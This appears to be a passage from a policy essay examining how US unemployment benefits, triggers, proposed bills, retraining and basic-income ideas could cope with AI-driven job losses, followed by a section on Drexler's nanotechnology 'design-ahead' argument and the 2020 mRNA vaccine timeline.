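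Equitable Growth calls the triggers flawed and says the programme has played a very limited role in recessions. Congress has instead passed temporary extensions nine times, most recently during the pandemic.

### What happened in 2020

When the pandemic closed businesses in March 2020, new unemployment claims rose from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million. The previous weekly record was 695,000, set in October 1982. These figures come from *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (Evermore, 2026), a history of the pandemic response for the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers' rights.

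Congress acted quickly, and President Donald Trump signed the CARES Act, the main relief law, on 27 March, two weeks after declaring a national emergency. The act created three temporary programmes: one for people who didn't normally qualify, such as the self-employed, one that gave extra weeks to people whose benefits had run out, and one that added $600 a week to everyone's payment. Lawmakers chose a flat sum partly because many states' computers could not easily calculate a percentage of each person's wages. As a result, many people received more than they had earned.

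States took longer to pay the money than Congress took to pass the law. Evermore recounts that nearly every state's computer system crashed in April under the number of claims and the work of adding new programmes. Some ran on COBOL, a programming language from 1959, and New Jersey's governor publicly appealed for volunteers who knew it. The Labor Department's inspector general later found that, after the law passed, states took an average of 25 days to start paying the $600 supplement, 38 days to start paying people in the new eligibility programme, and 50 days to start paying the extra weeks of benefits. These averages measure the time to each state's first payment, and many claimants waited longer.

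By May, international crime rings were filing large numbers of false claims. The new eligibility programme at first let applicants certify their own circumstances, which sped up payments but also made fraud easier. Some states temporarily stopped all payments while they worked out how to block false claims, which delayed payments to honest claimants. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated that fraud across all unemployment benefits during the pandemic likely totalled $100 billion to $135 billion.

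Later decisions kept adding work for the states. The $600 supplement expired in July. On 8 August, Trump announced a replacement that states would partly fund, although many had no money for their share. Federal money for the replacement ran out on 5 September, before even half the states had started paying it. Negotiations in Congress dragged on until late December, and Trump signed an extension of the main programmes on 27 December, just before they were due to end. Even so, payments paused while states reprogrammed their computers.

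Still, the programmes paid $850 billion to 53 million people, and Evermore judges them remarkably successful. The episode suggests that governments can decide on aid much faster than they can deliver it. Even when Congress needs only two weeks to act, aid that takes 38 days to arrive is too late for the many people whose savings run out sooner.

States have made some improvements since then, but Congress halved the funding for them in 2023 and the Trump administration later took back money states had already received, Evermore reports. A surge in unemployment from AI might put less pressure on the computers, since it would probably build up over months rather than days. Persuading Congress could be harder, because in 2020 everyone knew why people were out of work and expected most of them to return, whereas economists already disagree about whether AI has affected hiring.

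### What a rise to 10% would involve

The US labour force was 170.5 million in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*. If unemployment rose from 4% to 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range, about 10.2 million more people would be unemployed. At 20%, the top of the range, it would be about 27 million more.

The strain on state agencies would depend on how fast people lost their jobs. The table assumes that each of the 10.2 million people files one claim, on top of about 200,000 ordinary claims a week.

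| Time taken to reach 10% | Extra claims a week | Total claims a week | Compared with the 1982 record of 695,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 196,000 | about 400,000 | well below |
| 3 months | 785,000 | about 985,000 | 1.4 times |
| 1 month | 2.4 million | about 2.6 million | 3.7 times |

The real numbers could be lower, because many people don't qualify or don't apply. They could also be higher if some people found work and others became unemployed in their place. But even the one-month case stays well below the 6.6 million of 2020. The agencies' computers could probably handle a rise over a full year, provided Congress didn't add a complicated new programme at the same time.

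Paying for benefits would be a greater strain. Suppose half of the newly unemployed received them, a higher share than today because people who have just lost jobs are more likely to qualify than new graduates. Recipients would rise from 1.7 million to about 6.8 million. At an assumed $450 a week, the additional 5.1 million people would cost $2.3 billion a week, or about $60 billion over 26 weeks. State trust funds held roughly $75 billion at the start of 2020. A balance that size would cover the extra cost for about 33 weeks if states could pool their funds, but they can't. In 2025, California still owed the federal government around $20 billion from the pandemic.

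A surge in unemployment might not activate the basic trigger for Extended Benefits. Unemployment insurance covers about 150 million workers, so 6.8 million recipients would give an insured unemployment rate of about 4.5%, below the required 5%. A state with average figures would pay no extra weeks of benefits at 10% unemployment unless it had adopted the trigger based on the ordinary unemployment rate. Unemployed people who never claimed benefits would not count toward the insured rate, even if they badly needed help.

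### Which figures would move first

Officials would learn of mass layoffs quickly, because the government publishes the number of new unemployment claims every Thursday for the week that ended the previous Saturday. The figures below show how recent each statistic was in early December 2026, except the Stanford figures, which came out in August.

| Indicator | Period covered | Published | Delay | What it can miss |
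|---|---|---|---|---|
| New claims for benefits | Week to 28 November | 3 December | 5 days | Graduates and others who can't claim |
| People receiving benefits | Week to 21 November | 3 December | 12 days | The same people, and those whose benefits have run out |
| Unemployment rate | November | 4 December | About 3 weeks after the survey week | People who have stopped looking |
| Hiring and job openings | October | 1 December | A month | Differences between age groups |
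| Stanford's payroll figures by age | June | 12 August | 6 weeks | Firms outside the ADP sample |

New claims for unemployment benefits are the fastest indicator, but also the least useful in the early stage, when employers stop hiring rather than lay people off. In late November 2025, weekly claims fell to 216,000, a seven-month low. Samuel Tombs of Pantheon Macroeconomics, a forecasting firm, warned in The Spokesman-Review's *US weekly jobless claims at seven-month low as layoffs remain low* that unemployment was probably rising faster than this suggested, because graduates looking for a first job and federal workers who had accepted buyouts couldn't claim. November's unemployment rate was first reported as 4.6%, the highest in four years, according to CBS News' *Employers added 64,000 jobs in November, but unemployment rate jumps*. The Labor Department later revised it to 4.5%.

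The number of people who remain on benefits is an earlier sign of weak hiring because it rises when claimants take longer to find work. Veronica Clark, an economist at Citigroup, recommended watching it in December 2026 for that reason, Khaleej Times reports. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks young workers in exposed jobs and is meant to be a leading indicator for the wider economy. It might provide months of warning, or none if remote work explains most of the gap.

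Early figures can also be wrong. The Labor Department first reported that employers had added 60,000 jobs in September 2026, then reduced the figure to 3,000, according to IBTimes UK. Holidays distort weekly unemployment claims, so officials would probably want several weeks of high claims before they acted. And the United States has no unemployment rate at all for October 2025 because of a 43-day government shutdown.

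## What can be put in place before the job losses come?

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to prepare for a surge in unemployment. Some bills would improve data collection so that officials notice a problem sooner. Others would let benefits expand without a new vote, or get the money and the agencies ready in advance. None had become law by early December 2026.

### Finding out why jobs are disappearing

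The weekly count of benefit claims already reveals mass layoffs within days, but not why employers are cutting jobs. The reason matters because people laid off in an ordinary recession can often wait for similar jobs to return, while people whose work AI has taken over may have to change occupation.

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, want employers to supply this information. Their AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would make large companies and federal agencies report every quarter on how AI is affecting their jobs (Maruccia, *A new bipartisan bill would force companies to reveal how AI is impacting jobs*). The Labor Department would compile the reports for Congress and the public. A company that dismissed staff in early January would report after the end of March, so the national figures might come out four or five months after the layoffs. Because of this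 delay, the act would help officials explain a surge in layoffs more than it would help them detect one early.

The answers might also be unreliable. Some companies may blame layoffs on AI because that sounds better to investors than falling sales, and others may not mention AI to avoid bad publicity. New York State added a question about AI to its mass-layoff notices in March 2025, and almost a year later no company had answered yes. The reports would also have to cover vacancies that companies leave unfilled because of AI, since much of the early effect seems to come from weaker hiring.

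Collecting better data has support in both parties. In June 2026, Mittal and Manning, of the research organisation GovAI, reviewed six bipartisan bills on AI and work. The Workforce Transparency Act, from Warner and the Republican Ted Budd, is gentler than Warner's bill with Hawley. FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts* reports that federal agencies would have 180 days to set up a way for companies to share anonymous, aggregated data. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support the bill. AI developers can see which tasks their customers hand over to AI, possibly long before any payroll changes, so their data could give the earliest warning. But participation is voluntary, and a company could stop sharing data once its figures became embarrassing.

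Other proposals would take longer to produce anything useful. The Workforce of the Future Act, from three Democratic senators, calls for a study of AI's effects on the economy within a year of enactment, according to FedScoop's *Amid AI boom, Senate Democrats eye agency-led push to protect workers*. If the response window is 12 months, as in the invented example at the start, the study could take up all of it.

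A bigger household survey might be a better investment, because the current one includes too few young graduates to detect modest changes. Gene Sperling and Jacob Leibenluft, who both advised Democratic presidents, have proposed giving the Bureau of Labor Statistics $1 billion over five years to track the labour market in real time. That is a small part of their $46 billion plan, which is described in a hostile Free Beacon article, *Democrats Eye $46 Billion Welfare Spending Blowout to Combat AI ‘Dislocation’*.

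### Extending benefits without a new vote

On 23 October 2026 Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, published a draft of the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. It would set minimum standards for state unemployment benefits, cover more kinds of workers and make benefits last longer in a downturn, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%, compared with the usual maximum of 26.

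The draft builds on a bill from 2025 that had the same top threshold and three lower ones. Senator Bennet's office's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) lists them:

| Average unemployment rate over three months | Extra weeks of benefits | Total with 26 regular weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 13 | 39 |
| 6.5% | 26 | 52 |
| 7.5% | 39 | 65 |
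| 8.5% | 52 | 78 |

The 2025 bill would also start the 13 extra weeks when the national unemployment rate rose quickly, even if it was still below 5.5%. It would fix two weaknesses of the existing Extended Benefits programme by having the federal government pay the whole cost instead of half, and by removing the look-back rule from the basic trigger. Without that rule, payments would not stop merely because unemployment had been high for two years.

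Wyden's draft adds a Transition Wages programme, which would pay people who lose their jobs to technology for up to 26 more weeks while they retrain. Blake also cites a report that support could last up to two years. These figures agree if the 52 weeks are added to 26 weeks of regular benefits, as they were in 2025, because 26 + 52 + 26 makes 104 weeks.

Transition Wages could be slow to start because someone has to decide whether AI caused a particular layoff. Trade Adjustment Assistance, an older federal programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition, had the same problem. Workers had to petition the Labor Department, whose investigators then decided whether trade was to blame. With AI the decision would often be harder, since economists with millions of payroll records still disagree about the cause. Longer benefits for everyone who loses a job would avoid the problem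 but cost more.

Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs have proposed a tax with a trigger. Their bill, one of several described in CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026), would tax tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process and generate, at a rate that rises with unemployment. Revenue would grow when workers most needed it. But the tax would also rise in a recession unrelated to AI, making AI more expensive for companies that were already struggling.

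Tax specialists have wider doubts about taxing AI. Leddy finds in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that experts of different political views keep returning to neutrality, the principle that taxes shouldn't favour one way of doing business over another. Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that lawmakers are choosing a tax before they have said what they want it to achieve. The aim matters because a tax meant to slow automation has to be high enough to change employers' decisions, while a tax meant to pay for benefits raises the most money if those decisions stay the same.

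### When the unemployment rate misses the losses

The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, so a trigger based on it can miss large job losses. Suppose a country has 1,000 adults, of whom 600 have jobs and 25 are looking for one. The unemployment rate is 4% (25 ÷ 625). Over two years, 60 people lose their jobs to AI. Twenty-five of them give up looking for work, 24 take worse-paid jobs and 11 keep searching. Now 564 people have jobs and 36 are looking, so the rate is 6% (36 ÷ 600).

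An 8.5% trigger would never fire in this country, even though employment has fallen by 6%, which in the United States would mean almost 10 million fewer people in work. If the 25 who gave up had kept looking, the unemployment rate would have reached 9.8% (61 ÷ 625) and the trigger would have fired. Because people who stop looking for work aren't counted as unemployed, the trigger becomes less likely to provide help as more people give up.

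The table compares five triggers in this example, assuming that losses come at a steady pace over the two years and every trigger uses three-month averages.

| Trigger | When it starts | What happens after the rate settles at 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment of 8.5% | Never | – |
| Unemployment of 6.5% (the present optional trigger) | Never | – |
| Unemployment of 5.5% (lowest step of the 2025 bill) | Month 19 | Stays on |
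| Rise of 0.5 points above the past year's low | Month 7 | Switches off within about half a year |
| Fall of 1 point in the share of adults with jobs, from its level before the losses | Month 8 | Stays on |

So the 2025 bill would extend benefits before unemployment reached its top threshold, but at 6% it would add only 13 weeks, its smallest extension.

Something similar happened on a small scale in November 2026, when unemployment fell despite job losses because people left the labour force. *Slowing Economy Bleeds Jobs in Underwhelming November Report*, a statement from the progressive advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, reports that 4.5 million workers also couldn't get the full-time hours they wanted, which isn't reflected in the main unemployment rate either. One month is weak evidence, and many of those who left may have retired.

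The trigger that responds to a fast rise in unemployment follows the Sahm rule, which Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, proposed in 2019 as a signal for the government to start sending people money. The rule compares the average unemployment rate over the latest three months with the lowest such average in the previous year, and a gap of half a percentage point signals a recession. It can fire early because it doesn't require unemployment to be high. But it can miss a slow rise. If the same two-point rise took five years instead of two, the gap would never exceed about 0.4 points and the trigger would never fire.

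The rule can also give false alarms. It fired in the summer of 2024, when unemployment rose partly because many immigrants had joined the labour force, and no recession followed. How much a false alarm costs depends on what the trigger starts. If 45,000 people a week ran out of regular benefits and the trigger wrongly stayed on for 26 weeks, about 1.2 million people would receive up to 13 more weeks of benefits at $450 a week, for a total of at most $7 billion. Little of that money would be wasted, because all of them would have been out of work for months. A false alarm would be a serious mistake under Sahm's original proposal, which was to send nearly everyone payments totalling about 0.7% of GDP in the first year, now more than $200 billion.

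An employment trigger would account for people who stop looking for work. But the share of adults with jobs also falls as a population ages, so a sensible version would count only people aged 25 to 54. Congress would also have to choose a starting level and decide when to update it. The trigger would still miss the 24 people in the example who took worse jobs, because they count as employed.

A fast-rise trigger could start modest help early, and an employment trigger could keep it going for as long as people were out of work. Together, they would cover the example better than a trigger based on any single number.

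Longer unemployment benefits would not directly help people who have already stopped looking for work, because claimants must be searching for a job, but they may keep others from giving up. In *Unemployment Insurance and Job Search in the Great Recession* (2011), the Berkeley economist Jesse Rothstein estimated that the benefit extensions that followed the 2007–2009 recession raised the unemployment rate in early 2011 by only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. At least half of the increase came from people who kept looking for work instead of dropping out.

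The usual objection to long unemployment benefits is that people search less and refuse more offers because taking a job ends their payments. The economist Greg Mankiw makes this argument in a textbook passage that the Free Beacon quotes. Rothstein's estimates weaken the objection, because they suggest that the effect exists but is small when jobs are scarce. It would probably be larger if a trigger extended benefits by mistake while employers were hiring.

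### Getting the money to people

A trigger saves little time if states are slow to pay, as many were in 2020. States could prepare by replacing old computer systems, agreeing on identity checks that stop fraud without blocking legitimate claimants, and rehearsing a change in benefits. These improvements would be useful in any recession, so the case for them doesn't depend on a forecast about AI.

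More generous rules would make the work harder. The 2025 bill would have replaced a worker's full wage during a public health emergency or other major disaster, a calculation that many states' computers could not easily make in 2020. States would also need time to meet the new minimum standards. The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would give them until 1 January 2028 to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits.

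Coverage is just as important as speed. In Kentucky, Florida, North Carolina and Virginia, fewer than 13% of unemployed workers received benefits in 2023, according to *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers*, from the National Employment Law Project, which has endorsed Wyden's draft. The draft includes a jobseeker's allowance for people the regular system leaves out, such as gig workers. In the 2025 version, the allowance was $250 a week for 26 weeks and also covered people looking for their first job, which would help the graduates whom AI may affect first.

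The allowance would be expensive even without a surge. About 5 million unemployed people received no benefits in November 2026. If 3 million of them claimed $250 a week, the allowance would cost $750 million a week, or $39 billion a year.

Several senators want AI companies to help pay. Mark Kelly of Arizona would tax the profits of large technology companies and put the money in a federal trust fund for benefits and training, according to World Journal's *擔心AI讓大批勞工丟工作 民主黨參議員提案擴大失業保險*, which summarises a New York Times report. Wyden would tax data centres and remove some of their tax breaks. Warner has proposed a National Workforce Transition Fund for retraining, tuition and grants to employers who keep their staff, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). He would pay for it by changing how AI data centres write off their equipment.

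A fund collected in advance would let the government start paying without first arguing about money, but it would have to be large. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) reports that Warner's tax change would raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years. The rise to 10% unemployment described earlier would cost about $60 billion in extra benefits in its first 26 weeks, so ten years of revenue from the tax would cover about three months of them. In practice the government would borrow, as it did in 2020, which would be harder if interest rates were high.

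### Does retraining work?

Almost every proposal includes retraining, but the evidence for it is mixed. The research firm Mathematica ran a large randomised trial of the main federal job-search and training programmes and published the results in 2017. Over 30 months, personal help from staff raised people's earnings, but adding an offer of money for training made little or no further difference.

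Studies this short may miss the benefits, because people earn less while they train. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), a study of Trade Adjustment Assistance, Benjamin Hyman followed workers for ten years. Some of the programme's investigators approved many more petitions than others, so similar workers were accepted or rejected partly by luck. Hyman found that the accepted workers gave up about $10,000 in income while they trained. After ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total, but they no longer earned more per year.

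Programmes that train people for particular employers or industries have done better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth, Hendra and colleagues, 2022) reviews randomised trials in which earnings rose by 14% to 39% in the year after training. But these programmes choose applicants carefully and mostly serve people on low wages. A 50-year-old accountant would find it harder to gain from learning a new trade, because he or she starts from a much higher salary.

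AI also makes retraining harder to plan, because someone must predict which jobs will still need people when the training ends. If AI improves quickly, a two-year course could prepare students for work that employers have started to automate by the time they graduate. Shorter courses would reduce this risk but teach less.

The proposed amounts are also small. The Workforce of the Future Act would provide $90 million for training workers in the occupations AI affects most. That is less than $9 for each of the 10.2 million additional unemployed people in the earlier example.

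Wage insurance pays people who accept a lower-paid job part of the difference between their old and new wages for a limited time. Trade Adjustment Assistance included a version for workers aged 50 and over. It paid half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years, if the new job paid less than $50,000 a year.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared workers just above and just below the age limit for wage insurance. Those who qualified were more likely to be in work and earned more in the long run, mainly because they found jobs sooner. The study concluded that wage insurance paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on other benefits. Congress has let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse, and the programme has accepted no new petitions since July 2022.

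Wage insurance would help the 24 people in the example who took worse jobs and whom every trigger missed. It needs no national trigger, because each worker's own loss of pay starts the payments, so it is especially well suited to job losses that are hard to see in the statistics. But it does nothing for people who can't find any job, and the good results come from a period when trade had put only a small group out of work. If millions of people were competing for the same openings, the subsidy would probably do less to speed up their search.

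### If the jobs don't come back

Supporters of better unemployment benefits disagree about how much these benefits can achieve. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* argues for a stronger safety net that supports people who lose a job for any reason until they find another. Nobody would then have to settle whether AI caused the job loss. A stronger safety net would also help in an ordinary recession, so the money would be well spent even if AI never caused mass unemployment.

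Equitable Growth objects that unemployment insurance was designed to replace income temporarily and steady the economy in a downturn, not to handle large, lasting shifts between industries. Someone whose occupation is disappearing may need several years and a different career. Longer benefits would still give them more time, but would eventually run out. Subsidies that pay companies to keep staff on shorter hours are limited too, since they preserve jobs that may disappear anyway.

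Others want a universal basic income, which would pay every adult a regular sum without requiring them to have had a job or meet any other condition. It would reach graduates, carers and people who have given up looking for work, and it would need no trigger. The main obstacle is cost. Paying $1,000 a month to about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, nearly half of what the federal government spends now. Taxes could recover much of this from people who kept their jobs, but Congress would have to raise them a great deal.

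The best recent American evidence comes from a trial by OpenResearch, a non-profit that received money from Sam Altman. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 who received $50 a month. Those who received $1,000 worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week, and their employment rate was about two percentage points lower. These effects are modest, but the trial can't show what would happen if everyone received the money permanently, or if there were far fewer jobs to return to.

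A related idea is to give people a share of the profits from AI. If companies replace workers with machines, some of the income that used to go to wages goes to the owners of the machines instead. A public fund that held shares in those companies could pass part of that income on to the public. Alaska does something like this with oil. It set up its fund in 1976, paid the first dividend in 1982, and now usually pays each resident between $1,000 and $2,000 a year.

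Such a fund would have to be enormous to replace wages. At a return of 4%, paying every adult $1,000 a month would take a fund of about $81 trillion, more than all the companies on American stock exchanges were worth at the end of 2025. A smaller fund could still pay a useful supplement, and its value would rise if AI made companies much more profitable. But it needs to start early, because once investors expect those profits, share prices rise and the government has to pay more or take the shares through taxation.

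Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) groups policy options by how severe the disruption might be. It suggests training grants and tax incentives for keeping workers in almost any scenario, and lists assistance for displaced workers and taxes on computing or tokens as options that might suit a moderate disruption. For the fastest changes, it suggests public funds with stakes in AI and new kinds of taxes. The paper presents these as ideas for discussion rather than firm recommendations.

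Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it sells the technology that might replace workers. Governments may be less inclined to restrict AI if they believe training and benefits can deal with the damage. Taxpayers would fund most of the cheaper measures on the list, while a token tax would fall directly on Anthropic. The list's structure is still useful because it lets a government prepare the modest measures now and work out the details of the expensive ones without adopting them.

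The disagreement is about whether people who lose their jobs will find comparable ones. If most of them do within a year or so, better unemployment insurance is enough. If they find only worse jobs, wage insurance matters more. A basic income or a public fund makes most sense if paid work becomes permanently scarce, which the employment figures for late 2026 don't yet show. Better unemployment insurance is the safest first step because it helps in all three cases, though it wouldn't be enough in the last. Public funds are the hardest to postpone because they need years to grow.

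### The bills after the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Wyden will chair the Finance Committee, which handles both taxes and unemployment insurance. In an October poll that Blake cites, nearly 80% of Americans called protecting workers in the age of AI extremely or very important.

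The majorities are still too small to pass a bill without help. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) points out that Democrats lack the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster and the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass some tax and spending measures with a simple majority, but the president must still sign the result.

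Trump has resisted anything that might hold back the AI industry, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). World Journal's summary says that most Republicans have followed him and that even the bipartisan Warner–Hawley bill has stalled. But unemployment benefits do not restrict AI, and Trump signed a far larger expansion of them in 2020. He may object more to the taxes on technology companies that would help pay for the benefits.

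Congress might nevertheless pass part of the tax package first. Akin notes that two Republican senators, Bernie Moreno and Hawley, have introduced their own bills against tax incentives for data centres, and thinks Congress is more likely to remove those incentives than to pass Wyden's new tax. The benefits have no comparable Republican support so far.

If Congress does nothing until unemployment rises, Wyden's draft would still save some time, because lawmakers could start from a finished text.

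## Could engineering done in advance make a technology arrive all at once?

Engineers, like lawmakers, can do some of their work in advance. The idea of design-ahead comes from the American engineer Eric Drexler. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that made nanotechnology widely known, he argued that finishing designs before the tools to build them exist could help a whole industry appear very quickly.

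### Designing for tools that don't exist

Drexler's starting point was that factories, even those that make computer chips, cut, heat and shape material trillions of atoms at a time, while living cells build with single molecules. A ribosome, for example, is a programmable molecular machine that follows instructions on a strand of RNA, linking amino acids in the order they specify to make a protein. Drexler expected engineers to design proteins that act as simple machine parts, use those to build better machines, and eventually make an assembler, a general-purpose device that would guide reactive molecules so that they bond where the designer wants.

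Engineers can design for an assembler before it exists because physicists already know the laws that govern chemical bonds, and because atoms of the same isotope are identical. A designer can therefore calculate how a molecular gear should behave, much as an aircraft engineer calculates the strength of a wing before building it. Drexler published many such calculations in *Nanosystems* (1992). He still recommended the approach in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), where he suggested a catalogue of molecular parts and finished designs for products such as computers and solar cells.

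Some inventions were designed before the tools to build them existed. Leonardo da Vinci's ball bearings and Charles Babbage's mechanical computer both needed parts more precise than anyone could then make, according to the Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a chapter of *Unbounding the Future* (1991), which Drexler wrote with Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit.

Babbage's case is less clear. In 1991 the Science Museum in London finished the calculating section of one of his machines, Difference Engine No. 2, from his drawings of the 1840s. The builders kept to the precision that Victorian workshops could have achieved, and the machine worked, so quarrels and lack of money may have stopped Babbage more than poor tools did. Although the museum didn't have to invent the machine, it had to correct mistakes in the drawings, and the project still took about six years.

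### Why Drexler expected a sudden change

Drexler expected more speed because an assembler system could make the parts for another. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that reviewed the subject in 2015, quotes his estimate that mature systems could double their own capacity in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. At 10,000 seconds each, thirty doublings would take three and a half days and multiply capacity by about a billion (2³⁰). Limits on energy, cooling and raw materials would probably slow the process well before then, but the owner would soon have enormous capacity and, thanks to design-ahead, an overhang of product designs that had lacked only an assembler to make them.

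Drexler thought this would be dangerous because a state that had already designed its weapons when it built the first assembler could build a decisive force before its rivals caught up. A lead of a few months usually matters less, since factories take years to build and rivals have time to respond. With fast replication, that lead might win a war, which would give rivals a reason to attack early or start secret programmes. *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, another chapter of *Unbounding the Future*, estimates that a military could go from a working weapons prototype to mass production "in a matter of days".

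The book nevertheless opposes a ban on research, arguing that a ban would end open civilian work and leave secret military programmes running. It recommends that the industrial democracies develop the technology together, partly because scientists who share laboratories can see one another's work.

Within each country, regulators would separate experiments from products. Researchers could build anything they liked inside microscopic sealed laboratories that let out only information. Everyone else would use "limited assemblers", which could make approved products but couldn't copy themselves. According to the chapter, these rules are mainly meant to allow time to develop defences.

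According to the same chapter, broad international regulation is probably not possible before nanotechnology exists, because people find it hard to take future technologies seriously. If the change then takes only days, governments would have little time to regulate it. *Policy and Prospects*, the book's next chapter, partly avoids this problem by starting its scenarios with primitive assemblers and allowing years of debate before better ones arrive. Governments would then have much longer to respond than the replication figures suggest.

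### Would untested designs work?

B. C. Crandall's book *Nanotechnology* (1996) covers the debate over a "two-week revolution", in which the first assembler would transform the economy almost at once. The main objection is that untested designs for complicated machines usually have bugs, so engineers would have to build, fail and redesign many times before the products were usable.

Suppose a machine needs every part to work, and each part independently has a 99% chance of working as designed. With 100 parts, the machine has about a 37% chance of working the first time (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 1,000 parts, the chance is about 0.004%. Engineers normally avoid this problem by testing parts separately and adding spares, but they can't test parts that can't yet be made.

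Drexler and his co-authors reply that the learning would be fast. According to *The Spiral of Capability*, also from *Unbounding the Future*, progress depends heavily on how long it takes to try an idea. Testing a new idea can take years or decades in spaceflight but only minutes or hours in programming. Even early molecular experiments should be fairly quick, because single chemical steps can take only seconds. A product that needs 50 rounds of testing would take 50 years at one round a year but about two days at one an hour.

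This is a good reply for a gear or a sensor, which engineers can check immediately with an instrument. It is weaker for a medical device, which doctors have to try in patients, and for any product whose faults appear only after long use.

Some critics doubt that early designs would save any time, since nobody has the tools to build from them. The nanotechnology researchers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle disagree, arguing in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that a feasible design would show more exactly which abilities toolmakers still lack. If they are right, design-ahead could help produce the first assembler sooner, as well as supplying designs for it to build.

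### Doubts about the assembler itself

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought that assemblers of this kind were impossible. He argued that a machine couldn't pick up and place single atoms because its "fingers", also made of atoms, would be too thick for the space available and would stick to the atoms they carried. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers and that his machines would guide reactive molecules into place, as enzymes and ribosomes do. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. The two published their exchange in 2003, and none of the people Open Philanthropy interviewed suggested that it had settled the matter.

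Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, had a narrower doubt about Drexler's plan, which begins with "soft" machines made of biological molecules in water and ends with "hard" machines that work dry. Jones was sceptical that soft machines could lead to hard ones at all. In water, random motion carries molecules to where they are needed, but a dry machine needs mechanisms to do this. Drexler himself advised keeping the water for as long as possible. Jones attributed the field's slow progress mainly to the difficulty of the science.

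Official reviewers were also unconvinced. Open Philanthropy reports that the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast or accurate such systems would become. Britain's Royal Society had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that the machines were possible.

The optimists' timelines have proved too short. At a Senate hearing in 1992, Drexler said that 15 years "would not be surprising" for major, large-scale applications, according to Reason's *It's a Small, Small World*. In 2004, Freitas and Merkle thought it plausible that an assembler could be developed in one to two decades. Both periods have ended without an assembler.

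Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, accepts that physics allows very advanced manufacturing but questions whether it would arrive suddenly. He explains in *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* that the first builder would gain its advantage more suddenly if its machines copied themselves quickly, its rivals were far behind and it had many product designs ready. Design-ahead supplies only the last of these conditions. If each doubling took a month, the thirty doublings above would take two and a half years.

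In a later Overcoming Bias post, *My Critique Of Drexler*, Hanson objects that Drexler shows how fast mature nanotechnology could work but gives no reason to expect it to arrive fast. Many intermediate technologies lie between present tools and a mature assembler. Hanson guessed that the world had covered 10–30% of the distance in 27 years, leaving one to three centuries. His percentages actually imply 63 to 243 more years, so the estimate is very rough. It also assumes steady progress, which would be wrong if AI greatly sped up the research.

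Intermediate steps also shrink the overhang. A large stock of designs becomes usable at once if an assembler arrives fully capable, but manufacturers can work through the stock in stages if tools improve gradually. The same is true of other overhangs, such as the spare computing power that might be waiting for the first brain emulation.

Most of the five people Open Philanthropy interviewed expected the important advances to be more than a decade away. They also thought it extremely unlikely that dangerous abilities would surprise someone who followed the field closely, unless a government developed them in a secret project like the Manhattan Project. They disagreed about how plausible such a project was. Five people is a small sample, but it included Drexler and some of his critics, so their agreement that a surprise was otherwise unlikely carries some weight.

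### What happened with the 2020 vaccines

The mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 are a real test of how much fast design can achieve. Such a vaccine carries genetic instructions for part of a virus. The body's cells use these to make that part, and the immune system learns to recognise it. Once a company can produce one mRNA vaccine, it can design another largely by changing the genetic sequence. The table shows how long the American company Moderna needed.

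| Step | Date in 2020 | Days after publication of the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists in China publish the virus's genome | 11 January | 0 |
| Moderna and US government scientists finish the vaccine's sequence | 13 January | 2 |
| Moderna completes the first batch for human trials | 7 February | 27 |
| The first volunteer receives a dose | 16 March | 65 |
| The final large trial begins | 27 July | 198 |
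| Moderna announces the trial's first results | 16 November | 310 |
| The US regulator authorises the vaccine | 18 December | 342 |

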